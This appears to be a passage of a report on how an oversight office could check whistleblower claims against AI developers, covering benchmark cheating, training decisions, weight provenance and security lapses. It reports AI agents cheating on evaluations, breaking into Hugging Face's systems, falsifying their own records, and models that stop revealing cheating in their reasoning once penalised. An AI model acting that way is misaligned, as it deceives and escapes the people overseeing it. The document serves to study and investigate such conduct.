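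The drop came almost entirely from a few tasks that required making software run better, and Opus 4.6 is good at such tasks generally. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result. A screener could easily mistake such a gap between public and private tasks for proof of a leak. The gap is a reason to look further, but an allegation that a company deliberately trained on a test needs evidence from its training records.

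### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol dispute

The engineer's 27 would mean much less if the model had cheated to get it, and cheating is common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on a set of cyber tasks cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so an investigator can't settle the matter by questioning the model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (December 2026) reports that cheating rates in tests by the security company Gray Swan ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

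People who agree that a model cheated may still disagree about what to do with its score. METR faced this problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

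| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Two honest experts could disagree about these results. The first wants to know how much useful work Sol can do. She counts cheating as failure, because a customer who asked for working software has received nothing if Sol cheated, and she gets 11.3 hours. The second objects that this treats Sol as unable to solve those tasks when it may just have found an easier route. He excludes the cheating attempts and gets 71 hours. However, Sol cheated on several of the long tasks most useful to METR for measuring a strong model, and excluding those attempts leaves no data for them. His interval therefore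 extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the attempts as successes seems hardest to defend, since reading an answer is no evidence of being able to work it out. It can be reasonable in a cyber test if the model had to break into the computer that marks its work, because that takes a skill the test was meant to measure. Opening an unprotected file doesn't demonstrate that skill.

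How Sol compares with its rivals depends on which rule is used. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It instead used other test results from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

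An office faced with such a dispute can investigate it without deciding which expert is right. It can ask whether the company chose its rule before seeing the results, applied the same rule to earlier models, and stated in its report how much the conclusion depended on the rule. A company that switched rules after an unwelcome score would need a good explanation, even if the new rule was sound.

Finding cheating requires reading many transcripts, and evaluators increasingly use AI models to help. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes two such tools, Docent and Inspect Scout, and a test in which an AI judge flagged 23 cases of agents misusing test data. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, people checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent flagged. This shows how often the tool raises a false alarm, but not how much cheating it misses.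 To estimate that, the office's specialist should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the tool passed. If she reads 30 and finds no cheating, up to about 10% of the rest could still contain it.

The same transcripts may show whether the model recognised that it was being tested. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. Recognition matters most when a company claims that a model behaves safely, because a model that behaves well under observation may not do so elsewhere. The specialist needs the model's unedited reasoning, since a summary may omit remarks about being tested. Such remarks are evidence that the model recognised the test, but their absence does not prove that it didn't. To find out whether recognition changed the model's behaviour, somebody has to rerun the test without the clues that it is a test.

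### Whether the published report matches the results

The last check needs the least technical skill. An investigator recalculates the published score from the raw results and compares the number of runs in the log with the number in the report. She then reads the drafts to see which caveats were removed and by whom. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. To find that out, an investigator needs the company's internal records.

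A discrepancy may be accidental. At OpenAI, a separate team wrote the public safety documentation, and its leader, David Robinson, was neither a programmer nor a data scientist, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. A caveat can easily be dropped when engineers run a test and other people explain it to the public. The investigator should interview both groups and ask the engineers whether they saw the final text.

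Reports by outside evaluators need the same check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on Sol before METR could publish it. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions as a result. It acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. If a company cites an outside report in its defence, the office should ask for the version the evaluator wrote before the company saw it.

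### Reading transcripts or running the test again

Reading the existing transcripts is enough to settle a dispute about what happened during the evaluation, such as how much time the model had, whether its tools worked or whether it cheated. In the engineer's case, the specialist should start with the 27 tasks that the model apparently solved. If it cheated on eight or more of them, its score without those tasks is at most 19, which is below the threshold. If each transcript takes one or two hours, which is a guess, she would need three to seven working days. She needs the complete transcripts, the task instructions and the scoring code, but no access to the model.

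The office has to run the test again when the transcripts don't contain the answer. The company may have deleted them, or kept the model's actions without its reasoning. There may have been too few runs, or nobody may have tried the settings that matter. A re-run with the loophole closed is also the only way to learn whether the model could have solved those eight tasks legitimately. But a re-run can't prove that the company misreported the original result, since a model with a correctly reported score of 27 could score 24 the next time.

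METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work involved in an evaluation. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness and fix any faults that make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. They then run each task in the main set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes about a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair and several people have to review suspected cheating. METR already has the tasks, the harness and the staff, and an office without them would need much longer.

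Computing can also be expensive. Running The Last Ones 40 times with each of two checkpoints could use up to 8 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed average price of $5 per million. A cheaper design is often good enough. If the only question is whether the model can do the eight suspicious tasks, the office can repeat just those eight instead of all 50.

Access may be harder to get than money. The office needs the exact checkpoint, because the public version may differ or refuse to carry out attacks. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness. The office should ask for at least as much. It also needs a safe place to run the test. Anthropic told developers in November 2026 that models with their safeguards off may probe beyond the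 test environment, and Ryan reports that the company had paused many of its own evaluations that involved internet access. If the office can't contain the model, it should have someone else run the test.

### Criticism of the evaluators' own methods

The company may respond to an unfavourable finding by criticising the specialist's methods, and sometimes it will be right. METR's time horizons, a widely quoted measure of AI progress, have drawn much criticism, most sharply in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. To measure how long tasks take people, METR recruited engineers largely through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, so most earned more by working slowly, despite bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own software, its staff engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the engineers it recruited. A model with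 a "five-hour" time horizon might therefore be doing work that takes a real expert one hour.

Witkin also argues that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in these human times, and concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". METR did not comment before his article appeared, but its staff have addressed most of these points elsewhere. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors agreed that top engineers would be faster and that people overstate the precision of the results. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, officially 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He stood by the long-run trend. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every model's time horizon, and the speed of improvement stays the same.

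Witkin replies that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks. This seems to be his strongest argument, and METR's author mentions a colleague with a similar worry. When METR enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). In its March post, METR calculated that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

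METR also found a mistake of its own. It assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An unnecessary term in the calculation had made the resulting curves too flat, and removing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Even without the mistake, the formula can give a better model a shorter time horizon. When METR redid the calculation as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve can reach 50% at a longer task length.

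An office can use METR's work despite these criticisms, but it has to check whether each one applies to the claim in dispute. Doubts about how long tasks take people would seriously weaken a finding that a model can do a day's work unaided, but they don't affect whether the engineer's model solved 11 tasks or 27, because counting solved tasks doesn't require human times. The office's specialist should also publish her own analysis choices and report how much the result changes under other reasonable ones.

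### The findings an office could state

Before issuing a finding, the office should let the company correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits, with safeguards to stop the company from influencing the conclusions. The engineer should have the same opportunity, if the office can reach her safely. The finding should name the checkpoint and settings it covers, because a later version of the model may behave differently. It may also need to address parts of the complaint separately, since the company could have had a good reason to prefer the short runs and still have misled readers by leaving out the long one.

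Four findings should cover most cases:

- *Misreported.* The published account differs from the records in a way that would change a reader's conclusion. The office could say this if at least 20 of the 27 solutions were honest, the rules had no time limit on the day of the run, and the report presented 11 as the most the model could do. It doesn't have to show that anyone intended to mislead.
- *Correctly reported but weak.* The figures match the records, but the test can't support what the company concluded from them. A single short run, for example, is weak evidence that a model is safely below a threshold. AISI took care to avoid this fault in its Mythos Preview report: its simulated networks had no active defenders, so it wrote that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.
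- *A defensible difference of method.* Both figures are accurate under rules that competent evaluators use, and the company chose its rule in advance and disclosed it. The two experts who disagree about Sol are in this position.
- *Cannot be determined.* The records are missing, or the office can't get access to the right checkpoint, or there are too few runs and no means of adding more. The office should state exactly what was missing and whether the company was supposed to keep it, so that nobody mistakes the finding for a verdict that the engineer was wrong.

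## Checking claims about training decisions and security lapses

The office has to use records and witnesses to reconstruct the nine days in which the engineer's managers let a faulty training run continue, and the six weeks in which a former contractor's account could still copy the model's weights. It can often rerun a test whose score it doubts, but repeating a frontier training run would cost more than any such office is likely to have, and even a perfect repeat would not reveal what the managers knew when they decided to carry on.

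An investigator should start with the records and build a dated timeline to take into the interviews, because people's memories of a decision change once they know how it turned out. A message sent on the day of the decision deserves more weight than a memo written the week after the complaint arrived.

### Records of a training decision

Large training runs leave plenty of records, partly because engineers need them to restart a run after a crash.

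| Record | What it can establish | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Run configuration (the settings that start a run) and its history of changes | Which weights the run started from, which data and rewards it used, and when anybody changed them | Someone who has launched or maintained large training runs |
| Data inventory | Which datasets went in, where they came from and in what proportions | Someone who has assembled training data |
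| Reward design, with samples of scored answers | What kind of behaviour earned reward | Someone who has trained language models by rewarding their outputs |
| Saved checkpoints | How the model behaved before and after the decision | Evaluation specialist |
| Approvals, meeting notes and messages | Who knew about the problem, what choices they had and who decided | General investigator, with help on the jargon |
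| The safety framework in force that day | What the company had promised | Lawyer, with a specialist for the technical terms |

The framework is the easiest of these to get wrong, because companies revise their frameworks and the version on the website may be newer than the decision.

In the engineer's case, a specialist could sample scored answers from each of the nine days and count how many earned their reward by tampering. A share that stayed near 0.1% would suggest a minor fault. If the share rose from 1% to 30%, the run was teaching the model to tamper, and whoever was watching the reward figures had good reason to stop it.

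The company says the nine days made no measurable difference to the model. The office can check this without retraining anything if the company saved checkpoints from before the fault appeared and from after the repair. It should also ask how the company measured the difference. Suppose staff gave each checkpoint 100 tasks, and the earlier one tampered with its checks in 2 tasks and the later one in 6. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.28, so the company could truthfully report no significant difference even though the rate had tripled in its sample. To detect a real rise from 2% to 6% reliably, the company would need about 400 tasks for each checkpoint.

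Even a large enough test can't show whether the managers decided badly, because they had to choose without knowing the results, and a reckless decision can turn out to be harmless. The office therefore needs to work out what the managers knew on each of the nine days, what they would have lost by pausing, and whether anyone with the authority to approve continuing had done so.

### The Pangu dispute

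Public disputes about training show how much outsiders can establish without these records. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had expanded the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by its competitor Alibaba, and trained the result further.

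As evidence, they compared a kind of fingerprint from each model. Each layer of a language model contains four large grids of numbers, or matrices, that control which earlier words the model attends to. Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers in each matrix were spread (their standard deviation) in every layer, which gave a curve from the first layer to the last for each type of matrix. They rescaled the curves to remove differences in overall size, then calculated the correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen's, where 1 would be a perfect match.

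The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, which average 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models and found that most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family came close to 0.9. They also tested a model that Alibaba is known to have made by expanding a smaller one, and found that the fingerprint survived the expansion.

Huawei's AI laboratory denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). TMTPost reported that the GitHub post that made the allegation had also cited a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's released code. The notice is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Huawei acknowledged that it had drawn on other companies' open-source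 code, and a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the weights.

A self-described Huawei employee then published a long account in Chinese. According to the English summary in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*, the author alleged that one laboratory inside Huawei had repeatedly taken competitors' weights, first from Qwen 2.5 and later from DeepSeek-V3, while another team struggled to train large models from scratch on Huawei's own chips. The author also alleged that the first laboratory had tried to remove traces of Qwen by training on dirty data. The author had only heard this last claim from colleagues, so an office would treat it with more caution and would need to find those colleagues or the data to check it.

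Zhang and Goldstein (2025) have since tested this type of evidence more thoroughly in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. In their tests, HonestAGI's method correctly classified 99.6% of a standard set of model pairs. They also trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Their own method matched only the models that shared a starting point, which suggests that similar data alone does not make two models' weights match. But they noticed that models trained on the same data can develop similar features in their attention layers, the part of the model that HonestAGI measured. They list Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin" and say that their method is not meant for making direct accusations.

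In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) built a public tool that combines four such fingerprints. It picked the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With only 107 comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore describe a positive result as "statistically consistent with derivation" and never as proof. No tool of this kind can detect distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers, because no weights pass between the two.

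Outsiders could therefore establish that Pangu's weights were unusually similar to Qwen's, but not who at Huawei knew about it or whether anyone had meant to deceive. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless later accused Huawei of potentially fabricating its technical report. Both models were public, so anyone with the right skills could have repeated the calculation, yet Bin Adil and Aamir recall that the argument ran in the international press "with no neutral party able to rerun the numbers".

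An office with access to Huawei's records could probably have resolved the main question in days. The run configuration should identify any weights loaded at the start, and the first entries in the training log would provide a check. A model with random weights can only guess the next token, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens its error (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token) begins near ln 150,000, or about 11.9. A model that starts from trained weights normally begins far lower. Pangu used a different vocabulary from Qwen's, which could have raised its starting error even if it started from Qwen's weights, but the error would then have fallen suspiciously fast. A specialist who has watched such runs would know what to look for, and could compare the earliest saved checkpoint with Qwen directly in case somebody had edited the log.

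### The Llama 4 allegation

A dispute about training data leaves outsiders with much less to examine. In April 2025, just after Meta released its Llama 4 models, an anonymous post alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the later stages of training. According to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the poster claimed to have submitted a resignation over the practice and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, replied that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that". VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reported that he blamed the models' uneven performance on faults in how other companies had set them up.

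Outsiders did catch Meta entering a version of Llama 4 on LM Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, that was tuned for conversation and was not the version people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not specifically forbid this and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental", but the ranking didn't make clear that the score belonged to a different model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His remark supports a complaint about selective reporting, but doesn't show that anyone trained on the tests.

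Since Llama 4's weights were public, researchers could look for signs that it had memorised test questions. A common method is to give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, appeared to have memorised 31.5% of a set of mathematics problems when at most eight words were missing, but only 5.5% when at least 25 were. A model can often guess a short ending, so an investigator who hides only a few words will flag too many models. Even a model that has memorised a question may have learned it from a web page that nobody at the company knew contained it.

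To learn whether Meta deliberately trained on the tests, an office would need the data inventory for the later stages of training and a search of those datasets for the test questions. Al-Dahle's denial and the anonymous post could both be true if leaders suggested mixing in test questions, as the post alleged, but nobody acted on it. The office would therefore also need to check messages for the suggestion.

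### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a framework

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California's SB 53. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring additional safeguards for such a model, to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. One phrase in the framework might matter more to this dispute than the training and testing records.

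OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had said in the safety report released with the model that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

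This involves two disputes. A lawyer can take the lead on what the framework required on the day of release. An investigator could help find out when OpenAI's staff first adopted their reading of it. The company's explanation is much more believable if staff were already treating autonomy as a condition in internal notes from months earlier than if the idea first came up in the week before launch.

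Judging whether the model had long-range autonomy requires an evaluation specialist, and OpenAI's own account leaves considerable doubt. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and had relied on substitute tests and its internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule the ability out, because an earlier and weaker model had already been the best in the world at completing long tasks unaided. A specialist would want to know which tests OpenAI used, what score would have counted as autonomy, and whether OpenAI chose that score before seeing the results.

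OpenAI also seems to have handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report for the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity and applied that label as a precaution. But OpenAI left out the extra safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy on tests that the company admitted were imperfect. There may be a good reason for the difference, and an office should ask for it. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

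### Disagreement over reasoning that people can monitor

Experts can agree on every fact in a dispute and still disagree about what the company should have done. They might disagree, for example, about whether to train and release a model whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor. Today's most capable models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can have a second model read it for signs of trouble. Some training methods make the written reasoning less informative, and under some designs the model would not reason in words at all.

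In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught about 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, compared with about 60% for a monitor with access only to its actions. When they trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They concluded that developers may have to accept somewhat weaker models in return for reasoning that people can monitor.

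Later that year, researchers from several companies and universities described this kind of oversight as valuable but fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They urged developers to measure how monitorable a model's reasoning is and to consider this when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it.

A developer has some reasonable counterarguments. The written reasoning was never fully reliable. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Other safeguards, such as closer monitoring of the model's actions, might make up for the loss. A company may also believe that a more capable model would be useful enough to justify some loss of oversight, particularly if competitors are about to release something similar.

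If an employee reports such a decision, a specialist can measure how much harder the new model is to monitor and check whether the company told the truth about it. She can also say whether the other safeguards catch what the monitor now misses. Suppose she finds that the monitor's success rate has fallen from 95% to 80%, that the managers knew this, and that the framework sets no minimum. Her expertise doesn't entitle her to decide that 80% is too low. Specialists with the same expertise disagree about that because they differ over how much risk society should accept and who should decide.

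The office should then report the measurement and state that no rule covers it. It can recommend that the company's board or a regulator set a minimum. If it upheld the complaint only because its own specialist would have been more careful, the company could fairly object that a different specialist would have cleared it.

### A checklist for security lapses

Assessing the engineer's complaint about the contractor's account takes a different kind of specialist. Someone who has trained large models for years may never have judged whether an access log is complete or traced what an intruder did on a network. A security investigator does both routinely, but may not know how many copies of the weights a developer keeps. There can be dozens of checkpoints besides the released version, plus copies on the machines that run evaluations and on those that serve customers. The office will usually want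 a security investigator to lead, with a few hours of help from someone who has worked on a developer's training systems.

| Question | Records to ask for | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the control exist? | Written policy and system settings from the time | Did a rule require the company to close contractors' accounts, and by when? |
| Did it work? | Records for other accounts, past audits, alerts and the responses to them | Did this one account slip through, or did forty? |
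| What was exposed? | The account's permissions and a list of every system that held weights | Could the account copy the complete weights, or only some files? |
| Can the office trust the logs? | How long the company keeps logs, who could alter them or switch them off, and a second source to compare them with | Do the logs cover all six weeks? |

A company may have an excellent written policy that nobody follows, and an auditor who reads only the policy will approve it. Suppose an engineer reports that a former contractor's account was left open. To find out whether the company usually closes these accounts on time, an investigator could draw a random sample of 30 contractors who left in the past year and check when the company closed each one's account. If three of the 30 accounts stayed open for more than a week, the engineer has found part of a larger problem, and the company doesn't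 answer it by replying that nobody used the account the engineer reported.

The office needs the access logs to check that reply. Suppose the company deletes its logs after 30 days and the engineer writes on the day the account finally closes. The logs then cover only the last 30 of the 42 days, and the company will keep deleting another day of them each day until it is told to preserve its records. The office could report only that it found no sign of copying in the 30 days it could examine, which is a much weaker statement than "nobody used the account".

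A second source can sometimes supply missing evidence, as the Depository Trust Company could have in the Madoff case. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. If the developer rents its computers from a cloud provider, the provider's traffic and billing records may show whether that much data left the network, and the developer's staff can't edit those records.

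The investigator should also check whether anyone turned the monitoring off. When state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, they cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. A gap in a log may have an innocent cause, such as a failed update, so the office needs somebody who can tell that from a deletion.

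### The Zatko, Baig and Aschenbrenner cases

Three well-known complaints about security at technology companies came from people who understood the systems. In each case the company had dismissed the person by the time the complaint became public, and none appears to have led to a published technical finding on the main allegations.

| Who complained | Main allegations | The company's reply | Who looked into it, and the result |
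|---|---|---|---|
| Peiter Zatko, former head of security at Twitter (2022) | About half the staff could reach sensitive systems, roughly half of the servers ran outdated software, and Twitter had misled regulators | It had dismissed him for poor performance, and his account was a "false narrative" | He filed disclosures with the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and testified to a Senate committee. No agency appears to have published a finding on most of his claims |
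| Attaullah Baig, former security manager at WhatsApp (2025) | About 1,500 engineers could reach users' data and copy it without leaving an audit trail | It had dismissed him for poor performance, and he had distorted his colleagues' work | The US Labor Department's workplace safety agency dismissed his complaint of retaliation. He sued Meta, WhatsApp's owner, in September 2025 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher (memo 2023, public 2024) | OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets | It had dismissed him for leaking information, not for the memo, and it disagreed with his description of its security | Colleagues, managers and some board members read the memo. No outside body is known to have assessed it |

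Zatko's allegations were the easiest to check because he put numbers on them. With Twitter's list of servers and its access settings, an investigator could have counted how many servers ran outdated software and how many employees could reach the sensitive systems. Establishing what anyone had done with that access would have been much harder. Zatko said that Twitter kept no record of which engineers entered its live systems or what they did there. If he was right, the company lacked the records that would have shown any misuse, and closing such a case because no misuse was found would reward the company for failing to keep logs.

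The agency that dismissed Baig's complaint had to decide whether Meta had punished him for raising concerns, which it could do without finding out whether 1,500 engineers had that access. Meta can fairly cite the decision in the dispute over his firing, but it is very weak evidence about WhatsApp's security. An office that receives a similar complaint should check what any earlier body was asked to decide before relying on the outcome.

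Aschenbrenner's memo was more a judgement than a claim of fact, because security can be sufficient only against a particular kind of attacker. A system that keeps out ordinary criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service. A specialist would first need a standard to compare OpenAI with. One is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND, which defines five levels of security according to the attackers each should be able to stop. An office could ask which level OpenAI had reached at the time of the memo and which level it had told its board or the public it was aiming for.

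Aschenbrenner said that he received a formal warning after sharing the memo with board members, and that when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. An employment lawyer could investigate that disagreement, as with the October 2026 dismissals. But finding out whether the memo was right would require a security specialist with access to OpenAI's systems as they were in 2023, or to good records of them.

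## Investigating inside the company: access, time and computing

The records that would settle the engineer's complaints are inside the company, so the office has to get someone in to read them. In the best-documented case of outsiders doing this at a frontier developer, METR conducted an inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 with help from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

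In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This intrusion, rather than an employee's complaint, prompted the inquiry. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the intrusion and agreed to let the investigators in. An office that follows up an employee's concern will often face a company that denies the problem, and will have a source to protect. The inquiry is still a useful guide to that work, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the investigators received, how they checked it and what they could not find out.

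### What the inquiry took

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. The original plan was a single two-day visit. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits to run OpenAI's models and estimates that it spent about $400,000 of them analysing the records.

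The team spent six days on site, but the whole process took four weeks, from agreeing terms with OpenAI on 29 July to publishing on 26 August. During that time it also wrote and repeatedly rewrote its report, negotiated for more data, and received four rounds of comments or redactions from OpenAI. An office that plans staff time only for the visits will run out long before it has a finding.

Computing caused some less obvious delays. OpenAI's models have filters that block requests about hacking, which hindered the team's analysis of transcripts about hacking until OpenAI provided a version without them. OpenAI also limited how fast the team could use its models, at first to 40 million tokens a minute and by the last visit to 400 million. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, $400,000 buys 80 billion. Using that many would take a little over three hours at the last limit but 33 at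 the first, so a team with plenty of money could have spent most of a two-day visit waiting.

Most employee concerns will need far less than this. The engineer's complaint about the cyberattack test involves 50 tasks and at most a few hundred transcripts, and one specialist could read the important ones. But a complaint that a company ignores what its agents do in everyday use could easily be as large as the Hugging Face case.

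### How more records changed the findings

On each visit the team had more to work with, and its conclusions changed accordingly.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the agents' messages | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, because it did not know how complete the records were |
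| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | How the agents had reasoned, and that most of the relevant activity was probably missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The order of events, and that agents had falsified some records |

(There are more entries than messages because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.)

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts, and on the second visit the team learned that it had done so by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. Such a search finds events that the company already knows about, but it may miss everything else, even if the people running it are honest.

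The team estimated how much was missing by checking the transcripts against the messages, which were a separate record of what the agents had done. It drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It found the transcripts for only three of the 15. The sample is tiny, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of all attack messages with a matching transcript is about 4% to 48%, so the transcripts very probably covered less than half of the attack.

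OpenAI then searched more carefully and found six of the 15. That result alone would not have settled the question, since the interval becomes 16% to 68%. But OpenAI also repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack. It could trace only 25% of them and estimated the true figure at roughly 30%.

For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time they covered every agent in the relevant tests whose transcript mentioned the place where the agents kept their messages. The team sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to the agent responsible. METR concludes that the agents in its final set accounted for well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one untraced message in 100 is compatible with about 5% missing overall. Many transcripts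 also had small gaps, so METR estimates that it saw a bit over 90% of what the agents did on their main message board.

The team discovered only with the larger set that agents had falsified some of the records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The ones the team found were small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. If the investigators had left after the planned two days, they would have relied on transcripts without knowing that some contained false entries.

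This kind of test cannot detect anything missing from the list. Agents had also communicated in a few other places, and METR thought it unlikely but possible that some messages had changed before OpenAI copied them.

An office could test the engineer's company in the same way. The software that assigns computing to each run keeps a list of jobs, and a cloud provider's bills can serve as a second list. The office would pick jobs at random and ask for the transcript of each. If the company has withheld 10% of its runs, a sample of 30 will include at least one withheld run about 96% of the time. Sampling is a poor way to find a single missing run, though. If the run that scored 27 is one of 40, a sample of ten will include it only a quarter of the time, so the office should check all 40.

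The team also had to build its own timeline, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it. Half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times. They then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. When a company says a full set of records would take too long to produce, an office can often ask for a small sample and use it to check a substitute that is quicker to produce.

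### Using AI to read the records

No one person could have read all 1,300 of these transcripts. METR says that many ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of three million tokens is about 2.25 million words, which would take 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If that were the average length, reading them all would take one person about a century of full-time work.

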